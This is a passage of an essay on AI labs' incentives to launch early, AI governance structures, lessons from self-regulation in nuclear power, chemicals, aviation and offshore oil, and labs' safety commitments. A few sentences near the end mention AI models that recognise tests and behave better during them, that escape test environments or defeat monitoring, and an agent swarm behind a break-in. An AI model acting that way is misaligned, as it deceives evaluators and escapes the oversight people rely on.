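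Companies have usually kept only a small part of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, the public will gain much more from it than the labs do, even if the labs are worth trillions of dollars.

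### An earlier launch is worth less than the whole product

Large benefits to users make a quick launch easier to justify. In the first worked example, users gained as much as the company, so the company should have borne half the harm. If users instead gained $14 for every dollar of profit, roughly the ratio of consumer surplus to revenue in 2024, the company would need to bear only one-fifteenth of the harm, about 7%. A company that bore 10% would be slightly too cautious.

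That ratio compares having generative AI with having none. A user who waits a week for an upgrade still has the old model, and probably a rival's too. Suppose a company earns $25 million by launching an upgrade a week early, but $20 million of that would otherwise have gone to a rival. If users gain $5 million from the better model, launching early is worth $25 million to the company and only $10 million to society. The company would have to bear two and a half times the actual harm to launch early only when society benefits overall.

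A company is more likely to launch too early when its new model mainly takes customers from rivals than when it offers something people have never had. The first ChatGPT gave many people a new kind of tool. But an upgrade that moves a lab from second place to first for two months may earn the lab a lot of money without helping users much.

### Concentrated gains and scattered risks

Suppose a launch adds 1% to Anthropic's value, or about $11 billion, and creates $22 billion in expected harm spread evenly over a billion people. Each founder gains about $200 million before any gifts to charity. Each of the billion people has an expected loss of $22, which is too little to make most of them study a system card or join a campaign. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that small groups with large stakes often defeat much bigger groups because each member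 of the small group has a reason to act, while people in the large group can hope that somebody else will.

Users' gains are also spread across many people, which is one reason those who would benefit from an earlier release rarely campaign for it. But the company earns money by serving users, which gives it a reason to promote their interests that it doesn't have for a scam victim who has never used the model.

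Founders aren't indifferent to danger. A disaster could destroy most of their fortunes, and Amodei has repeatedly warned about the risks of AI. Even Karpf (2026), in the critical essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions and notes that he did not let it delay the listing.

### How much risk is worth taking

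In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Even someone who cares only about their own life should accept some risk in exchange for a large enough gain. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American spends in a year, and that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

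One common way to do this is to assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If AI multiplies someone's spending by G, accepting a one-off risk of death δ is then worthwhile when

(1 − δ) × (6 + ln G) > 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A person whose spending would double should accept a risk of up to about 10%, while someone whose spending would rise by 1% should accept only up to about 0.17%. The first person would approve a launch about 60 times as dangerous as the second would, even if both cared equally about staying alive.

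In Jones's main example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If extra money loses its value relatively slowly as people get richer, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If it loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. The results differ so much because people who are already comfortable have less reason to risk their lives for more money when it adds little to their lives.

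By this reasoning, the very rich shouldn't be the most willing to risk their own lives. Someone who already spends 1,000 times the average would accept about a 5% risk of death to double their spending under the first assumption, and less than 0.01% under the second. The conflict is more serious for harms that decision-makers are unlikely to suffer themselves, such as scams or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Jones's model doesn't include such harms, because any catastrophe in it kills everyone.

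Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk from AI if it could cure diseases, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. If AI doubled a person's remaining years, that person could rationally accept a risk of death of up to 50%, even without becoming any richer. A patient with a fatal illness may therefore want a faster launch than a founder does, while a healthy young person who expects little from AI may want a slower one.

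### Giving someone else a say

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Law professor Stavros Gadinis explained the difference to the Associated Press with the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would be a bad owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). But the law mostly allows directors to put safety first rather than requiring it. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so the victims of a launch can't.

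Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They elect three of the company's seven directors and nominate a fourth, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve that nominee. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Some risk assessments need their approval, but otherwise their main power is to replace directors, which is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. Mowshowitz adds that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

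The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, it can appoint and remove every director of the business, and its safety committee can halt a release even if it meets all the company's own safety thresholds. But the foundation also gains financially when OpenAI's value rises. At the 2025 valuation, a 1% rise would be worth $1.3 billion to it. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces this conflict for him.

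When a charity owns a large stake in an AI company, the gains are shared more widely, but the charity also has an incentive to want a successful launch. Anthropic's trustees don't have that incentive because they gain nothing from a launch, while the company has promised at least 5% of its stock, worth about $55 billion, to a public benefit fund.

### Sharing a windfall

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In one illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output (about $120 billion today) and half of any profits above 10% of world output.

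No lab is close to having to pay under the clause, so it would do little to change a launch today. Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies about $7 billion in profit a year. The clause could matter more in a race for AGI, because a winner who has to share the prize gains less by winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the share of the prize that losers miss out on would lower the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%.

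OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which from 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave anything above that to its non-profit parent. The 2025 restructuring abolished the cap before any investor had reached it. A promise to share large profits is easy to make when those profits look unlikely, but investors have more reason to fight it as the profits become more likely.

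### Have these structures changed a launch?

Nobody has publicly identified a launch that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopped. Managers announced the best-known delays of 2026, to GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next training run. The managers may have been more careful because they expected objections, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

OpenAI's board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Staff, who were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so it wasn't a dispute over a launch. Still, the episode showed that a board with full legal authority can lose to people who have a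 lot of money at stake and can take their skills elsewhere.

Founder control may have made Anthropic's November delay easier. The founders have enough votes to defeat a shareholder proposal for a faster schedule, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes the company as insulated from investor pressure. The same votes would protect the founders if they decided to launch early. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026), said that either you trust the founders and the company's trust to balance society's interests "or you don't".

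## How other high-risk industries have policed themselves

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee each watch only their own company. In some dangerous industries, companies have agreed to watch one another. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. American nuclear plants became much safer while their owners inspected each other. But chemical companies that signed a voluntary code seem to have cut their pollution no faster than companies that didn't. In aviation and offshore oil, the government relied heavily on industry experts, sometimes with terrible results.

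| Industry | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | What a violator faces | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | An industry institute, on top of federal rules | Institute staff and experts from other plants | A bad rating, dearer insurance, pressure on its chief executive | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Chemicals | A trade association | At first nobody, later outside auditors | Very little | Public opinion and published pollution data |
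| Aircraft design | The government | Largely the manufacturer's own engineers | Grounding of the aircraft | Regulators at home and abroad |
| Offshore oil before 2010 | A trade association, whose standards the government adopted | A small government staff | Small fines | A weak regulator |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power, which hurt even utilities that had done nothing wrong. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. As the book's title suggests, another serious accident at any plant could have ruined all the owners.

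The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO and its members write standards that often go beyond federal rules. Teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between full reviews by 18 to 25 experts and smaller visits. Many of the inspectors work at other plants. The teams watch the staff at work, put control-room crews through simulated emergencies and score the plant from 1 to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the result in person.

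The public never sees the scores, but chief executives hear about one another's bad plants. All of them must attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who ran a utility with dozens of power stations, said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but was less sure about his coal plants.

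If embarrassment doesn't work, INPO can approach the utility's board and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. INPO also gives its reports to the insurer that the utilities jointly own, and a poor result can raise a plant's premiums. The nuclear power blogger Jack Devanney argues that it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

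INPO can also draw on the NRC's authority. If a utility breaks a federal rule and doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

INPO took time to gain this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by strengthening it. Running INPO now costs about $110 million a year, paid mostly from members' dues. That is a little over $1 million for each American reactor, or roughly what a large reactor earns from selling electricity in a day.

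### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have become much safer by the usual measures. According to the NRC, the average number of unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007, and workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth. A later NRC fact sheet reports that the average number of significant events a year has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

Researchers can't tell from these trends how much INPO contributed, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it. They have no similar plants outside INPO for comparison.

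The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose licence reviews took 10% longer later reported about 4% fewer safety events a month. Reactors with longer reviews may have differed in other ways, though the result held up under many statistical controls. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's lobby group NEI, estimates that risk at typical plants fell by a factor of three to seven over 20 years, partly because the NRC concentrated on the most important dangers. Jeff Place of INPO gives most of the credit to the people who run the plants, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

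The profit motive may also have helped. Around 2000, utilities whose prices the government controlled sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors, and they produced more electricity. Hausman's summary for LSE (2014) mentions fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes, although such events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise.

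An independent owner earns nothing while its reactor is shut down, so it has a financial reason to prevent malfunctions. This is another case of competition improving safety where the company itself loses money when something fails. But competition can't explain the progress of the 1980s, when the utilities still owned the reactors.

INPO's inspections also missed at least one serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December but let its owner keep running it until February.

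Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew what to look for and could put pressure on the managers of bad plants, so INPO probably made reactors safer, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### A chemical code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe, and the public saw the chemical industry that way.

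The industry's American trade association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

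To test whether the code worked, King and Lenox used emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than companies outside it. A second method, which followed each company over time, found no significant effect, but it relied on companies joining or leaving, and few did so after the start.

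The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years, so the fall in members' emissions does not by itself show that Responsible Care worked.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses several ways a self-regulation programme can fail. A polluting company can join to improve its image, a member can promise more than it does, and any company in the industry can benefit from the better reputation that others have paid for. A code may make matters worse if neighbours and regulators stop watching because of it.

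Companies choose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If the companies that find pollution hardest to cut are the ones that join, the code will look less effective than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of its methods uses pressure on a company's other plants to predict whether a plant will be in the program. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join, all its plants join, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. The Louisiana plant then gives a fairer test of the code. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

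Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting theirs by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of progress. The exact size is doubtful, because an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to a plant's size, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither paper found that the code reduced pollution on average.

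The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If both estimates are at least in the right direction, the code reduced explosions and leaks but not everyday pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the people who breathe the pollution live outside the plant.

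The association later tightened the programme. It replaced the old codes in 2002, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it also required outside certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King wrote that a government report credited his work with Lenox for helping the programme "achieve its promise".

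Later research doesn't support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. But the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one without polluting less.

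### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737, which dated from the 1960s. Then, in July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, because this would be much quicker.

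The bigger engines changed how the aircraft, the 737 MAX, handled in some conditions. Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The company also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

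In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing another 157.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed Boeing's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf, which made some sense because they knew the aircraft better than anyone in government. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) had presented aviation's use of industry engineers as a model for oil companies. Between the 1950s and 1991, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, even though the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

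The FAA had once chosen these engineers, and they had reported to its specialists. But by the time Boeing designed the MAX, a system that began in 2009 let Boeing choose them and had them report to Boeing's managers. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did.

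The US Navy handles the same conflict by dividing authority. A manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. The Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years between 1915 and 1963. It introduced this system after a sinking in 1963 and has not lost a submarine certified under it since.

In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the MAX crisis at more than $18 billion, and the plane remained grounded in the United States until November. In 2021 the company agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

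Liability changes behaviour only if the people in charge estimate the risk reasonably well. A company that expects a 1% chance of losing $18 billion should be willing to spend up to $180 million to avoid it. Boeing could have made the 737 MAX's software compare readings from two sensors for far less. Even a potential loss that large didn't prevent the crashes, probably because managers under pressure to catch Airbus didn't believe the danger was real.

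### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation also produced one of the most successful forms of cooperation on safety. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

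Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected safety warnings for the whole aviation industry. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports.

Safety reporting works in aviation because it requires very little of an airline, which doesn't have to delay a flight or give up a customer, and because the person who reports gains some protection. But people can still fail to act on warnings, as they did before an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators then found from pilots' reports and FAA data that helicopters had set off at least one collision alarm a month on passenger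 aircraft there since 2011.

### Offshore oil before and after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote most of the industry's safety standards, and the government turned many of them into regulations. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist. People from the industry told the commission that API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach. For years API resisted a rule that would have required each company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety. Britain had adopted such a requirement after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

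The resulting federal rules had serious gaps. They contained no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well, and BP's contractor, Halliburton, used cement that had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in the work may explain part of this, but *Changing Business as Usual* makes a reasonable case that regulation and company culture matter a great deal.

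BP had also been judging safety by the wrong measures. It reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period in which an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Counting injuries measures how often people slip or cut themselves, which has little to do with how likely a refinery is to explode. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took a fall in everyday complaints as evidence that its model wouldn't help with a biological weapon.

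The commission wanted a new enforcement agency and an industry safety institute modelled on INPO, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of API. The centre helps members share lessons and approves the outside firms that carry out the safety-system audits federal rules have required since 2013. It publishes combined figures for its members, so a company with a bad record faces less embarrassment than a nuclear utility would.

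The Gulf has had no comparable disaster since, but this is weak evidence that the centre works. If such disasters happened once every 40 years on average, there would still be about a two-thirds chance of none in any 16 years. The spill also gave other companies a good reason to be careful, since it had cost BP about $65 billion by 2018.

### When self-regulation works

As before, a safety measure pays for itself if the extra profit (R) and the company's share of the harm avoided (s × H) exceed its cost (C). Self-regulation can add a penalty:

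R + s × H + q × F > C

Here q is the probability that inspectors catch a company that skips the measure, and F is what the company then loses. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and brings the company $4 million in benefits. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it, F has to exceed $12 million to deter the company from skipping it. If they catch one in twenty, F has to exceed $120 million.

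Under the original Responsible Care, q and F were both close to zero, so it could encourage mainly measures that already paid for themselves. This fits the evidence that accidents fell but pollution didn't. Outside certification raised q, at least on paper, but did little to raise F. INPO has a high q because expert inspectors visit often, and it can make F large through insurance, a chief executive's standing and the threat of a shutdown.

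Companies rarely agree to punish themselves without a strong reason. Nuclear utilities had one because an accident at a careless plant would have hurt the reputation of the careful ones too. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but theirs depended on what the public believed about pollution, which they could improve through publicity. A reactor accident is much harder to explain away. A shared reputation therefore seems to encourage companies to police themselves most when failures are visible.

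King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may have to impose the penalties, because companies could use penalties against their competitors and antitrust law limits how far they can punish one another. The outsider can be a regulator, an independent certifier or the press, as long as it can find out what a company is doing. The FAA could have stopped the Boeing 737 MAX but didn't have enough information, partly because it relied on Boeing to provide it. Pollution researchers had the information but no power to act on it.

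### Applying these lessons to AI

A handful of companies build the leading models, which gives frontier AI one clear advantage in policing itself. Their chief executives could easily meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do, and a small group can notice when a member breaks its promises. Most of the other conditions for self-policing are weaker in frontier AI.

The labs don't yet share a reputation in the way nuclear utilities did. There is little sign that the break-in at Hugging Face turned customers away from AI as a whole. A lab may gain from a rival's accident, as Airbus did when Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded. A much worse accident could change this, but then the AI industry would be setting up a body to police itself only after the accident, as the nuclear industry did when it founded INPO after Three Mile Island.

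Competition makes cooperation harder too. When INPO began, most American utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a plant manager could teach a neighbour how to prevent a leak without losing business. AI labs compete for the same customers, and sharing their safety methods can reveal how they train their models. This may be manageable, since nuclear companies kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete. INPO expects its members not to use what they learn through it to gain an advantage over each other.

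INPO's inspection schedule would be too slow for AI. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eleven months after releasing GPT-5.2, so inspectors who visited every two years would miss most models. They could examine how a company makes decisions rather than each model, and INPO itself has monitored plants continuously since 2014. But the chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that companies can have good procedures and still get bad results, so inspectors would need to test at least some models themselves.

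Those tests are less reliable than a nuclear inspector's. An unplanned reactor shutdown is unambiguous, whereas some AI models can recognise a test and behave better during it. The best AI equivalent of an unplanned shutdown may be an event such as a model escaping its test environment or defeating its monitoring, which a company can count before anyone is seriously harmed.

A shared system for reporting such events confidentially would probably be the easiest practice to copy. Meta and Anthropic have both had incidents that resemble OpenAI's. A lab that learned of another lab's incident early enough could check its own test environment, just as TWA could have warned its pilots if it had known of the earlier incident. The system would need to protect people and companies that report incidents from punishment for honest mistakes, without hiding serious harm from the people who suffered it.

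Penalties would be harder to arrange. A poor INPO rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, but AI labs can buy only limited insurance, so a poor rating would currently cost them little. An inspection body for AI would need another way to penalize a lab that fails, such as large customers that refuse to buy from it or a regulator able to stop a launch.

Foreign competition also makes it harder for the AI industry to police itself. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators around the world set up an international association that also inspects plants. Two Chinese companies belong to its Atlanta centre, which INPO runs, so even political rivals can inspect each other's reactors. But Chinese and American power stations don't compete for customers, whereas the two countries' AI models can compete almost anywhere. And once people have downloaded a model, inspecting the company that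 made it does little to control how they use it. Cooperation has limits even in nuclear power, where INPO reports that American export controls have reduced what it can share with operators abroad.

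## How AI companies police themselves

AI companies have made many public promises about safety since 2023, but no body with INPO's influence enforces them. The earliest promises applied regardless of what rivals did. Later ones allowed a company to relax its rules if a competitor was less careful, and in 2026 the leading labs began to discuss limits that would apply to all of them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

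In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

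*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13% and the average company 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, had the six highest scores.

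Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. On the three questions about this, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of them.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything either, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. The more basic fault, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did.

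The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company trying to catch up could launch a model as powerful as GPT-4 without being bound by them. The commitment to label AI content covered sound and images but not text, so OpenAI could comply without using its text watermark.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that other companies had published safety documents months after a launch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

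### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI revised its safety framework the same week. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Before lowering a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

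Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, replied that competitive pressure "really governs their decisions". Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated a document it had no strict duty to write.

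Anthropic had such a clause before OpenAI did. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

If anyone can already get a dangerous ability from one company, a second company protects few people by withholding it. But this reasoning causes trouble when every company follows it, as an invented example shows. Suppose one lab sells an unprotected model that creates a 10% annual risk of a serious attack. A second lab then drops its safeguards too, and the risk rises to only 11%, because most attackers already had what they needed. If the first lab then restores its safeguards, attackers move to the second lab's model, and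 the risk falls only to 10%. Each lab can truthfully report that it adds just one percentage point of risk, although together they create the full 11%.

A conditional promise can also encourage restraint, because a lab gains less by cutting corners if it knows its rival will do the same. This works only if the labs can see each other's safeguards. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps outsiders, but OpenAI can't use it to check whether a rival's filters work.

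### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, said that if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that rule. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest measures are in the second group.

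Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that when a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Apart from competition, it said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to reach the highest level of security without a state's help. According to *Time*, Anthropic would now consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

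Kaplan's claim is too strong if Gan's race model is roughly right, because in that model a single lab can lower the risk considerably by nearly stopping its research. The condition about being ahead makes some sense, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a larger gap can take more safety precautions. But when the lead changes every few months, a lab can nearly always find a reason to doubt that it is ahead.

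Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic partly addresses this with its regular Risk Reports, in which it must at least explain publicly why it is going ahead. In one respect the policy has been a poor guide to Anthropic's behaviour, because the company's November delay did not depend on its rivals. A company can therefore show more restraint than it has promised, though outsiders can't rely on it doing so.

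### Employees ask for a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included co-founders and chief scientists. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

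The letter was not binding, and companies gave up nothing by signing it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it was also partly a company's message to the government. The letter is useful mostly because it showed each lab that many people at its rivals also wanted to slow down. Knowing this helps only if labs race mainly because they expect the others to.

The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose later in 2026 show that a lab can slow down alone for some weeks, though neither has tried a delay of a year.

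In September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and because the swarm of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every lab, then setting common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but left the speed limits to collective action.

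### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese company signed. Under the accord, a company that trains and launches frontier models should have four layers of control:

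1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after launch, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

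The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties, though it mentions that laws might follow one day. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

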